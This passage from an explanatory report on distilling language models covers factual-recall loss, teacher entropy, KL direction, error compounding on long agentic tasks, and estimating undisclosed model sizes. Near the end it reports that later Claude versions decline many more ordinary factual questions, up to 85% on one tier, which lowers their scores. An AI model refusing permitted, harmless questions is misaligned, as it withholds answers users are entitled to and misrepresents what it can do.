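| Gemma 3 4B | Distilled | −1 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Distilled | −1 | −12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Distilled | 0 | −10 |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B | Pruned and distilled | −5 | Not tested |
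| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Fine-tuned on a teacher's text | +4 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuned on a teacher's text | −5 | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 27B | Teacher of Gemma 2 2B | −4 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Parent of the Llama 3.2 models | +1 | +14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | A teacher of the Llama 3.2 models | −1 | +18 |
| Mistral Large 2 (123B) | No teacher known | −1 | −12 |

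On Li's questions, the ten compressed models average about 1 point below the trend line. About 90% of models should fall within 8 points of it, and all ten do. Limited capacity alone would produce this result. But the test would miss a deficit that most open models share, because the line was fitted partly to compressed models.

Even Nemotron Nano 2's 5-point shortfall may not reflect missing facts. It answered 39% of the tier 3 questions correctly and 11% wrongly, so it declined to answer the other half. Gemma 3 12B declined only about 2%. Li also tested two models called Ministral 3B and 8B, which are 5 and 7 points above the line, but doesn't say whether they belong to the pruned Ministral 3 family or to an older one with the same sizes.

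The results for references look worse for distillation. Smith and colleagues report that Gemma and Qwen models fall below the common line and Llama models above it, and attribute the differences to training procedure or data selection. Google distilled every Gemma 3 model in the study, while the Llama models furthest above the line had no known teacher. Distillation might therefore seem to explain the differences.

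The same models' results on other facts are evidence against this. Gemma 3 12B is 12 points below the line for references but only 1 point below it on Li's questions. Qwen3 8B is 13 points below the line for references without reasoning and 8 points below with reasoning, but 4 points above it on Li's questions with reasoning. If distillation had reduced the number of facts these models stored, the loss should appear on both tests. A shortage of academic text in their training data would lower scores on references far more than on founding years.

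Models can also differ this much for other reasons. Mistral Large 2 is as far below the line for references as Gemma 3 12B, although a model that large is unlikely to be a student. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, but their scores differ by 16 points. On Li's questions, Gemma 2 2B is slightly above the line, while its teacher is 4 points below.

The results for the compressed Llama models are largely inconclusive. The straight-line fit for references predicts a score below zero at 1 billion parameters, so it can't be used for Llama 3.2 1B. The curved fit predicts about 5%, and the model scored 8%. This score doesn't show much knowledge, because eight of the model's nine references for political science were the same book with different years.

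Training data therefore explains the differences between families better than distillation does, but neither study can rule out a loss of a few points from distillation.

### When the teacher is unsure

He and colleagues compared distillation directly with ordinary training, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. They trained 1-billion-parameter students at two stages. In pretraining, the students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. In mid-training, a later stage on selected high-quality text, the students started from a model that had trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on another 60 billion. Both stages used the same mixture of text and the same chat-trained teachers, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

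In pretraining, a moderate amount of forward-KL distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall compared with ordinary training. In mid-training, it still improved reasoning, but no mixture of distillation and ordinary training beat ordinary training alone on recall. The students learned new facts more slowly, though they didn't necessarily forget facts they already knew.

The explanation rests on **teacher entropy**, which measures how spread out the teacher's probabilities are:

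$$H_n = -\sum_v p_T(v)\,\ln p_T(v)$$

If the teacher gives "12" a probability of 0.98 after "7 + 5 =" and gives one other token the remaining 0.02, the entropy of its prediction is 0.10. If it splits its probability evenly over ten possible founding years for Eliot, Maine, the entropy is 2.30. In measurements by He and colleagues, the teacher's entropy was lower on mathematics and instructions than on general web text. Within each kind of text, the teacher's top choice was also more often correct where its entropy was low.

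Students also learn facts with low teacher entropy first. He et al. divided factual questions into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the start of the answer. After 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group and only 5% of those in the highest. By mid-training, most of the facts it had not yet learned were therefore ones with high teacher entropy.

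The loss function shows why this slows the student down. In forward-KL distillation at temperature 1, a training step pushes up the logit of the correct token in proportion to

$$(1-\lambda)(1-p_S) + \lambda\,(p_T-p_S)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are now the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the correct token alone, and λ is the weight on distillation. In ordinary training, with λ = 0, the push is $1-p_S$. The table gives the push as a share of that for a student that has barely started to learn a fact, with $p_S$ = 0.02.

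| Teacher's probability for the correct token | Half distillation (λ = 0.5) | Distillation only (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.30 | 64% | 29% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0% |

At λ = 0.5, He and colleagues measured about half the signal of ordinary training for the facts with the highest teacher entropy, under both forward and reverse KL. In the forward-KL calculation, that half comes entirely from the ordinary part of the loss, because the teacher adds nothing when it predicts these facts no better than the student does. With λ = 1, the setting that Busbridge and colleagues and Mistral preferred for pretraining, the student would get almost no signal about these facts.

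He and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training within each entropy group, and distillation did worst on the high-entropy facts. This comparison helps separate the effect of distillation from that of rarity, which makes a fact hard for any model to learn and also leaves the teacher unsure. They saw the same general pattern when a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model learned from a 1.7-billion-parameter one. It is unknown whether larger students behave the same way.

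The deficit may also be temporary. He et al. gave all their students the same further training as chat assistants, without a teacher. The gap in recall then narrowed, and with the larger teachers it sometimes reversed, partly because the ordinary students forgot more during this training. An evaluator who tests only the finished chat model could therefore find no deficit.

### When the teacher knows the facts

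A student can fail to learn facts even when it has enough capacity and its teacher is confident of the answers. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) sets up such a case with random lookup tables. Each table maps every pair of digits to a random third digit, so a model can't infer an entry from the others and has to memorise it. Each question gives two four-digit numbers, and the model has to look up all four pairs of digits.

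A student model was first trained on 20 tables and on chains of lookups, in which each step uses the previous result. Four copies of this student then became the teachers, in a 2×2 design. One learned five new tables, another learned to solve branching problems, in which separate parts are solved and then combined, a third learned both, and the fourth was left unchanged. Each teacher then taught the original student by on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

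Lack of capacity can't have been the obstacle. The five new tables contain 500 random digits, or about 1,700 bits, and even the smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters. The teachers were the same size as their students and had memorised the tables. The accuracies below are averages over four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

| Test of the student | Unchanged teacher | Teacher with the tested ability |
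|---|---|---|
| Branching problems with structures absent from all training | 0.7% | 79.1% |
| Single questions about the new tables | 0.03% | 13.1% |

The students learned the skill but few of the facts. To find out why, Tang and Yang varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, and whether training used forward or reverse KL. With student-written text, changing from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma 2 2B. Forward KL gave almost the same results with teacher-written text, so the gain came from the direction of KL. Student-written text mainly helped with the branching problems.

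In reverse KL, the student's own probability multiplies the push on each token. For the correct token's logit, the push is

$$p_S\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_S\|p_T) - \ln\frac{p_S}{p_T}\right]$$

Suppose the teacher gives the correct digit a probability of 0.991 and each of the other nine 0.001. If the student gives every digit 0.1, the reverse KL gradient on the correct digit's logit has a magnitude of 0.62, not far below forward KL's 0.89. If the student puts 0.991 on one wrong digit and 0.001 on the correct one, the reverse KL gradient falls to 0.014, compared with 0.99 for forward KL. The student therefore learns a fact poorly from reverse KL when it is confident in a wrong answer.

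An answer counts as correct only if all four digits are right, so the low accuracies understate how much the students learned. If errors at the four positions were independent, Qwen3-4B's 11% accuracy with reverse KL would correspond to getting about 58% of single digits right, and its 54% with forward KL to about 86%. Forward KL is still clearly better, but reverse KL did teach part of the tables.

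Tang and Yang also tried reverse KL on real questions. They fine-tuned a teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026, after which it answered 85% of them correctly. A student's score on the same questions fell from 11.3% to 9.6% after it learned from this teacher on them. A different teacher, trained on competition mathematics, raised the student's score on 201 new problems from 17.4% to 23.9%. The result for facts is much clearer than the one for mathematics, where the student solved only 13 more problems and the teacher scored 43.8%.

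Tang and Yang cite a study by Shenfeld and colleagues which found that on-policy distillation can teach facts. The teacher in that study was the student model with the new information added to its prompt. Letting the student write the text therefore need not cause the failure.

### Remedies for each cause

Forward KL trains the student on answers it considers unlikely, but it can only pass on facts the teacher has learned. The two sets of experiments don't conflict, because Tang and Yang's teachers were certain of the new tables, while He and colleagues' teachers were unsure of the facts their students lacked. A developer may not have to give up reverse KL altogether. ToDi, which mixes the two directions separately for each token in the vocabulary, reached 64% on the new tables and did better than either direction alone on the branching problems.

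For an unsure teacher, He and colleagues propose **Switch Distillation**, which ranks the tokens in each training batch by teacher entropy. The student learns from the teacher on the low-entropy tokens and from the document itself on the others:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tau^2\,\underset{\text{low entropy}}{\text{average}}\;\mathrm{KL}(p_S\|p_T) \;+\; \underset{\text{all others}}{\text{average}}\;\left(-\ln p_S(x_n)\right)$$

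Here $x_n$ is the actual next token. The method adds little computation, because distillation already requires the teacher's probabilities. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the student's reasoning score in mid-training was 71% higher than after ordinary training, while factual recall was 1 percentage point lower. After the student was trained as a chat assistant, its reasoning score was still 32% higher, and the deficit in recall disappeared.

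Switch Distillation still uses reverse KL where the teacher is confident. If the student is confidently wrong about a fact the teacher has learned, Switch Distillation could run into the problem that Tang and Yang found. They tested a related method that adds forward KL only where teacher entropy is high, and it reached just 14% on the new tables. Teacher entropy doesn't show which facts the student lacks. Their teacher was confident about the facts in those tables, so the method would rarely have added forward KL where the student needed it.

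None of these methods increases how much a student can store. A model that sends each token through only some of its parts can store more without a matching increase in computation. In Li's data, the total number of parameters predicts such a model's score better than the number it uses per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Smith and colleagues also found that scores follow total size. The model still needs enough memory for all its parameters, so this design helps little on a phone.

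With retrieval, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, so the model doesn't need to store the facts. Retrieval can also supply facts that weak training signals kept the student from learning. Smith and colleagues recommend it for the rarest topics, although they didn't test it. By their formula, a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to reach 90% reference quality on the rarest topic through size alone. Retrieval works only if the program finds the right document and the model can use it. Because it also changes what a test measures, evaluators have to turn it off to compare a student's stored facts with the size trend.

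## Long reasoning and long tasks

A student that has lost rare facts fails on individual questions. Many researchers expect a second kind of loss on long tasks, such as solving a competition problem in many steps or repairing a broken program. They think a student can imitate its teacher over short stretches but not over long ones. However, part of the gap on long tasks follows from simple arithmetic and would appear even if distillation did no special damage to the student's ability to do them.

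### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has $t$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the task. If errors are independent, the model succeeds with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the horizon length, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

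| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 97% | 74% | 5% | 23 |

If a teacher is 99% reliable on each step and its student 97%, a short test might not reveal the difference. Over 100 steps, the teacher succeeds 37% of the time and the student 5%. The student makes three times as many errors, so its horizon is about a third as long. This higher error rate is enough to explain the gap on long tasks, but someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the student had lost a separate ability to work for a long time.

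The formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. If the student corrects two thirds of its errors, its rate of uncorrected errors falls to 1% per step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 5% to 37%. Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. A model that never fails on half of its tasks and is 98% reliable per step on the other half has an average per-step reliability of 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks rather than the 37% the formula predicts.

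The tendency of errors to cause further errors matters only when a model could still recover from a mistake. If a single mistake makes the task fail, later errors don't change the outcome. Suppose a model's error rate is 1% per step until its first mistake and 10% afterwards. Over 100 steps, it makes about four errors on average, compared with one if the rate stayed at 1%, and so has more to repair.

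Errors compound in the same way on real tasks. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, tested six models as agents that issued commands to a computer, read the output and decided what to do next. Most of the 105 tasks had six segments, and a run ended at the first segment the model failed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, these rates compounded to 47% and 16%. The averages are geometric means, which reproduce the final success rates almost by definition, so their agreement with those rates doesn't show that errors are independent.

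### Reliability over a long task

Sinha and colleagues tested whether reliability stays constant, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant reliability of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but the model's first turn was nearly perfect, so it must have become less reliable afterward.

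To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all of those answers were correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that they had trouble with long prompts. The more wrong answers the history contained, the further accuracy fell, an effect Sinha and colleagues call **self-conditioning**. Very large models had almost no trouble with a long correct history, but wrong answers still made them less accurate.

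The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 did not drop even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, and found that removing the history also helped models without reasoning. A comparison between a student and its teacher therefore needs the same reasoning setting for both.

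Larger models in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families lasted for more turns than smaller ones. This is evidence about the effect of size, not distillation. Every Gemma 3 model is a student, so differences within that family can't show how much performance is lost through distillation.

### Exposure bias

Distillation could make a student less reliable on long tasks in ways short tests don't measure. A student trained only on its teacher's text never practises continuing after its own mistakes, a problem called **exposure bias**. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) describes how an early error can affect every later prediction.

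*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst case in which the accumulated error grows with the square of the text's length. In an invented example, a student makes a mistake at 0.1% of steps when the preceding text resembles its training data. If it recovers immediately from each mistake, it averages 0.04 wrong steps out of 40, and 0.08 out of 80. If each mistake instead makes every later step wrong, the averages are about 0.8 and 3.2. Doubling the length therefore doubles the errors when the student recovers, and roughly quadruples them when it doesn't.

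Some students come close to the worst case. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes models that developers converted to a less compute-intensive design, which compresses the preceding text into a running summary. After distillation on fixed text, these students did well on short contexts but could drift from their teachers in long outputs and fall into repetition. A mistake also corrupts the summary, so the problem may be worse for these models than for ordinary students.

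On-policy distillation instead trains the student on its own text, including its mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a 4-billion-parameter student that was asked how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave low probabilities to the words where the student's reasoning first went wrong, but not to the final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. The student thus learns where it went wrong, which it could not learn from a grade for the answer alone.

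### Reasoning models trained on a teacher's text

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and a set of smaller models that it had fine-tuned on R1's output. This is the best-known test of whether long reasoning transfers. Thinking Machines reports that the student built on Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, and the one built on Qwen2.5-14B scored 69.7%. Both learned from about 800,000 examples written by R1.

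A later 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student, built on Qwen3-8B with an updated R1 as its teacher, scored 86%. The reason for the gain is unclear, because the starting model was also newer and DeepSeek didn't specify the number of training prompts. Still, a model of about this size can evidently learn much more of this skill than the first 7-billion-parameter student did. These students all learned from fixed, teacher-written text, so exposure bias did not prevent them from producing long chains of correct reasoning.

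On-policy distillation can add to this. Thinking Machines reproduces figures from Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, in which a student first trained on teacher-written text and then received one of two further treatments:

| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
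| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation raised the mathematics score by 19 points and the science score by 8. The science score may have risen less because science questions also require facts, which students learn less readily. The comparison doesn't isolate exposure bias, because the later stages also gave the student more training.

Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student. The student reached 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 teacher-written examples, and 70% after on-policy training on about 77,000 more prompts. Thinking Machines extrapolated from the earlier trend and estimated that the student would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70% on teacher-written text alone. If that estimate is right, exposure bias slowed the student's training but did not limit what it could learn.

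*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that carefully tuned training on teacher-written text recovered the teachers' abilities about as well as on-policy distillation. It also cites work on agents in which students learned single tasks but got worse when the training combined several. A student's weakness on varied long tasks may therefore come more from mixing tasks in training than from the length of any one task.

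A teacher's reasoning can be too long for a small student to learn from well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which small students did not consistently benefit from long reasoning and did better with shorter reasoning from smaller teachers. This resembles the capacity gap, but the problem comes from the text the teacher writes, so a developer could avoid it by choosing shorter examples.

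### Students that act as agents

Tang and Yang found that students solved branching problems whose structures appeared nowhere in their training, so a student can evidently learn to combine steps. Failures on long tasks must therefore have other causes, at least in part. One possible cause is how the teacher grades a long episode.

In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, Zhao and Yu (2026) used on-policy distillation to train students in three simulated environments: household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and laboratory tasks in ScienceWorld. Episodes could last up to 30 turns, or 15 in WebShop. The table shows the share of tasks completed with a 9-billion-parameter teacher.

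| Environment | Teacher, 9B | 2B student before | 2B student after | 4B student before | 4B student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 63% | 15% | 58% | 43% | 66% |
| WebShop | 34% | 18% | 36% | 34% | 35% |
| ScienceWorld | 32% | 3% | 24% | 28% | 35% |

The 4-billion-parameter student matched its teacher in all three environments, but it had already come close in two of them before distillation. The 2-billion-parameter student is better evidence of transfer because it began far behind. After distillation, it nearly caught up in ALFWorld, matched the teacher in WebShop and remained 8 points short in ScienceWorld. Zhao and Yu trained each student only once, with reasoning mode switched off, so differences of a few points mean little.

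The students often failed by running out of turns. The 4-billion-parameter student did so in about a third of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld episodes and more than half of WebShop episodes. If exposure bias were the main cause, the student should have been reaching situations that the teacher couldn't handle either. To test this, Zhao and Yu had the teacher take over eight times from each of the situations where the untrained student's predictions differed most from the teacher's. From these situations, the teacher finished 44% of the time in ALFWorld, compared with 40% for the student. The figures were 10% and 6% in WebShop, and 28% and 19% in ScienceWorld.

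These margins are small, and the teacher usually failed as well, so many of the situations were hard. But the teacher did no worse than the student in them, which counts against the idea that its guidance was worthless. Zhao and Yu instead blame the grading, because a teacher that grades one token at a time doesn't account for how the episode ends. Checking one more shelf is sensible on its own, so the teacher gives it a good grade, even if the student has already checked ten and will soon run out of turns.

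As a remedy, Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful continuations while it graded the student's text. The teacher then gave lower probabilities to the student's hedging and searching. They trained a copy of the teacher to grade the same way without seeing the continuation, and used the copy for ordinary on-policy distillation. The 2-billion-parameter student's scores rose to 78% in ALFWorld, 58% in WebShop and 38% in ScienceWorld, all higher than the original teacher's, so the student's size had not been what limited its scores in these environments.

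Training on other models' text also helps small agents, though in one case only a little. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,272 runs by the six models they had tested. Its success rate rose from 2.6% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and from 3.4% to 9.1% on an easier set. The test tasks differed in form from those it was trained on.

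### Copying from the prompt

Agents have to reuse file names, error messages and earlier results exactly as they appeared. Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025), in *Distilled Pretraining*, found that distillation can weaken this skill. They trained 1-billion-parameter models with and without an 8-billion-parameter teacher, on up to all 1 trillion of the tokens used to train the teacher. Using the same text matters because a teacher trained on more text than its student passes on some of the benefit, which could hide any harm from distillation.

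When trained on less text, the distilled models were better than ordinary models at using information in the prompt, but their lead shrank as the training text grew. At 1 trillion tokens, they fell behind at finding a fact hidden in a long document and at answering from a passage that contradicted common knowledge. They kept their lead on ordinary reading comprehension and on most general benchmarks. Goyal and colleagues describe the decline as a loss of in-context learning, a term that also covers learning a new task from examples in the prompt, but their tests mostly measured finding and copying information.

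The explanation involves **induction heads**, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a training document contains "Mara works at the harbour" and later "Mara works at the", an induction head raises the probability of "harbour". This is the only right continuation, and the document gives it a target of 100%. A real teacher gives it a slightly lower probability, which adds noise to a clear example.

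Suppose the teacher assigns 95% probability to each correct token in an eight-token file path, and the student matches those probabilities exactly. If the student samples from them, it reproduces the whole path correctly only 66% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token would avoid these errors, so the error rate depends partly on how the developer sets the model to choose tokens.

The same softness helps when several continuations are right. After "I work at", the document shows one workplace, while the teacher's probabilities cover many. Goyal and colleagues reproduced both effects in an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before. Distillation helped the student learn faster which tokens could follow those with many possible successors. When they added a trigger token that was always followed by the same token within a sequence, an imperfect teacher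 made the student learn that rule more slowly.

Distilled models therefore gain more from repeated attempts. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained distilled and ordinary 1-billion-parameter models on 125 billion tokens. The two scored about the same on GSM8K with one attempt per problem, but with 16 attempts, the distilled model solved about 27% of the problems and the ordinary one 23%. An ordinary model trained on twice as much text did no better than the distilled one.

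A simplified case shows how this can happen. One model gives the same answer every time it attempts a question, and that answer is right for 60% of questions, so further attempts add nothing. Another model divides its attempts evenly between that answer and an alternative that is right for the other 40%. A single attempt is right 50% of the time, but at least one of four attempts is right 94% of the time. The extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right, for instance by running a program's tests. On a long task, an agent would also have to undo a failed step before it could try again.

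Goyal and colleagues partly repaired the copying problem by dropping the teacher's predictions for the 15% of tokens where they were most certain, and training the student only on the document's own next token there. Scores improved on two of the three kinds of test, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Switch Distillation, which He and colleagues proposed to protect factual recall, instead drops the teacher's predictions where they are least certain.

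The two remedies address different problems. A teacher's entropy can be high because the text could continue in many ways or because the teacher hasn't learned a fact. Its probabilities are informative only in the first case, and entropy alone doesn't distinguish the two. To protect both copying and recall, a developer might have to stop training on the teacher's probabilities wherever its entropy is very high or very low, but neither group tested that.

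### Long prompts and missing facts

Many models that are not known to be students also struggle to use long prompts well. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gave agents increasingly long descriptions of their surroundings. Most models scored above 70% at 8,000 tokens, and many of them would have looked nearly equal on a short test. Their scores began to separate at about 32,000 tokens, and on longer descriptions the best proprietary models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones.

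Missing facts can also cause failures on long tasks. Huang and colleagues built their tasks around details of real software that a model is unlikely to know in advance, such as the default settings of a particular version. The agents had no network access, so they couldn't look anything up. A student that has lost such facts has to discover them by trial and error, which uses turns and adds chances to fail. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap between models this explains.

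### Flagships and their cheaper siblings

A test can look long without requiring sustained work. Huang and colleagues define a task's depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before it can choose the next command. They estimated depth by finding the smallest turn limit at which at least one of two models could still pass. They examined automatically generated tasks from earlier datasets, and 94% of those that a model could solve needed no more than three turns. Their own tasks had a median depth of 40, which makes them a better test of sustained work.

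On these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44% of runs and GPT-6 Luna passed 20%. Both ran at medium reasoning effort in the same harness, the software that relays commands between a model and the computer. If every task had six segments, these scores would correspond to success rates of about 87% and 76% per segment. Part of the difference may come from Sol being a newer version.

DeepSeek's two V4 models show a different pattern. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran V4 Pro and the cheaper V4 Flash in the same harness at the same reasoning setting, with three hours per task and credit for partial progress. On the 47 tasks that came mostly from an earlier edition, V4 Flash scored 0.53 out of 1, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.57 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.54. This ranking implies that V4 Pro did no better than V4 Flash.

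The time limit may have helped V4 Flash. Across the whole benchmark, it averaged 290 calls per task to V4 Pro's 231, in slightly less total model time. V4 Pro also tended to finish late, taking a median of 141 minutes on the tasks it solved. Li and colleagues calculate that a one-hour limit would have moved V4 Pro from eighth place to 13th among the 15 models. Limiting steps instead of time could also change the gap between the two models.

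Like the gaps between siblings on Epoch AI's index, these differences don't isolate the effect of distillation. Large models, too, do much worse on longer tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of computer tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes.

Cheaper models do not always decline faster as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lengthened simulated physical tasks in four stages. GPT-5-mini's success rates were 93%, 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's were 96%, 26%, 11% and 4%. The models come from different developers and results varied widely between runs, but there is no sign here that the smaller model is especially weak on long tasks. *LUMINA* (2026) compared models of different sizes on artificial tasks and found that the gap between accuracy on single steps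 and success on whole tasks was about the same at every size.

To test the claim directly, a researcher could train two small models on the same text, one with a teacher and one without, measure how reliably each completes single steps, and use those figures to predict its success on longer tasks. If the distilled model fell further below its prediction than the other did, distillation would have weakened something specific to long tasks. If both fell equally short, the difference in their long-task scores would come from their single-step reliability.

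## When the lineage of a model is not disclosed

A researcher can run that comparison on small models trained for the purpose, but not on a commercial model whose history is secret. An outside evaluator may know only the model's name, its price and its answers. Without the model's size, training compute and **lineage** (the record of its parents and teachers), the evaluator has to guess what the trend predicts, and a wrong guess can make the model appear to fall below the trend when it doesn't.

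### What developers disclose

Meta named the parent and both teachers of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Nvidia and Mistral named the parents of their pruned models. Anyone can download these models and count their parameters. Developers rarely publish even the parameter count of models available only through a website or API. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, suggests that they have a commercial reason to withhold it, since size largely determines what a model costs to run and secrecy keeps customers from comparing that cost with the price.

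The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more disclosure, but mostly not to the public. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model's parameter count and training compute, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must keep it confidential. Businesses that build the model into their own products should receive the parameter count, but the Act does not require the company to tell them the training compute. The public gets a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the duties to provide information to authorities and businesses unless they pose a systemic risk.

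The Act's list of required details has no separate entry for a parent or teacher model, but a company would probably have to mention one when describing its training methods and the origin of its data. A regulator may therefore be able to calculate a residual that an outside evaluator can't.

### How a wrong size produces a false residual

Suppose a developer releases a student with 7 billion parameters, and evaluators assume it has 70 billion, like its teacher. Li's line for factual questions rises by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, so they expect a score of about 54%. The student scores 38%, which is what the line predicts for its real size, but the evaluators record a residual of −16 points.

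For a model that lies on the line, the false residual is −15.9 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the assumed size and the true one:

| Assumed size divided by true size | False residual |
|---|---|
| 2 | −4.8 points |
| 3.2 | −8.0 points |
| 10 | −15.9 points |
| 30 | −23.5 points |

Overestimating a model's size by a factor of just over three moves it from the trend line to the edge of the 8-point band that holds about 90% of models. Underestimating the size has the opposite effect and can hide a real loss. A 70-billion-parameter model that scored only 38% would look normal to someone who thought it had 7 billion parameters.

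Even when a model's size is published, an analyst can use the wrong parameter count. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so developers often state both the total number and the active number. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active ones. Li's main line uses total size and predicts a score of 66% for this model. Entering the active size instead would lower the prediction to 44%, and a model on the line would appear to be 22 points above it. The opposite mistake, entering the total size on a line fitted to active sizes, would create a false shortfall of about 20 points, because Li's version of that line rises by 14.4 points per tenfold increase in size.

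The model behind a product name can also change. Li cites a 2025 study in which Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 services that offered Llama models. The outputs of 11 services differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights. Quantisation, which saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits, could cause such a difference. An evaluator who tested one of these services but relied on the original model's size and training details might blame Meta's training for a drop in performance that the hosting company had caused.

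### Estimating size from factual recall

When a developer withholds a model's size, Li estimates it by using the factual line in reverse. For a score $A$ between 0 and 1, the estimated size in billions of parameters is

$$\hat N = 10^{(A - 0.242)/0.159}$$

A model that scores 70% would have about 760 billion parameters. To measure the error of such estimates, Li left out each of the 93 open models in turn, refitted the line to the rest and estimated the size of the omitted model. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of 3. The 90% prediction band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so a model that scores 70% could have between 240 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters.

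The estimates for the largest commercial models are weaker still. Only two of the calibration points lie above 1 trillion parameters, so Li's estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 depends on extending the line far beyond most of the data. The uncertainty band for that estimate runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Li also lists some large misses, including Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but an estimate of about 18 billion. Llama 3.1 70B is listed as overestimated by a factor of 3.5 to 4.2, but its current score of about 52% corresponds to only 57 billion parameters. Some of the listed misses may therefore date from Li's earlier scoring method.

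The method seems to work about as well for compressed models as for others. Their average shortfall of about 1 point would make the estimated sizes about 13% too small. Individual errors can be larger. For example, Nemotron Nano 2's 5-point shortfall would halve its estimated size.

A size estimated this way can't show whether a model has lost facts. If a 70-billion-parameter model lost so many that it scored 38%, Li's formula would estimate its size at 7 billion parameters, and its factual residual would be zero by construction. An evaluator could still use the estimate to judge a different ability, such as mathematics, but the model would then seem unusually good at it because the evaluator would be comparing it with much smaller models.

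### Refusals counted as ignorance

Li's scoring counts refusals as wrong answers, so a model that often refuses can look much smaller than it is. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth of the seven difficulty tiers, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. Taken literally, the scores correspond to 1.1 trillion parameters for the older model and 49 billion for the newer one.

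The estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's larger model, also change implausibly. The estimates without reasoning are 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li doesn't take this as evidence that the models shrank, because the later versions refuse to answer far more often, and calls the estimates for models that refuse often lower bounds. However, the refusals don't prove that the later versions still know the answers.

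One possible correction is to subtract something for each wrong answer, so that a model that declines loses less ground to one that guesses. Li refitted the line with several penalties:

| Points subtracted for a wrong answer | Fit to open models (R²) | Estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 | Estimate for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 538 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| 0.25 | 0.936 | 761 billion | 1.6 trillion |
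| 0.5 | 0.935 | 916 billion | 1.5 trillion |
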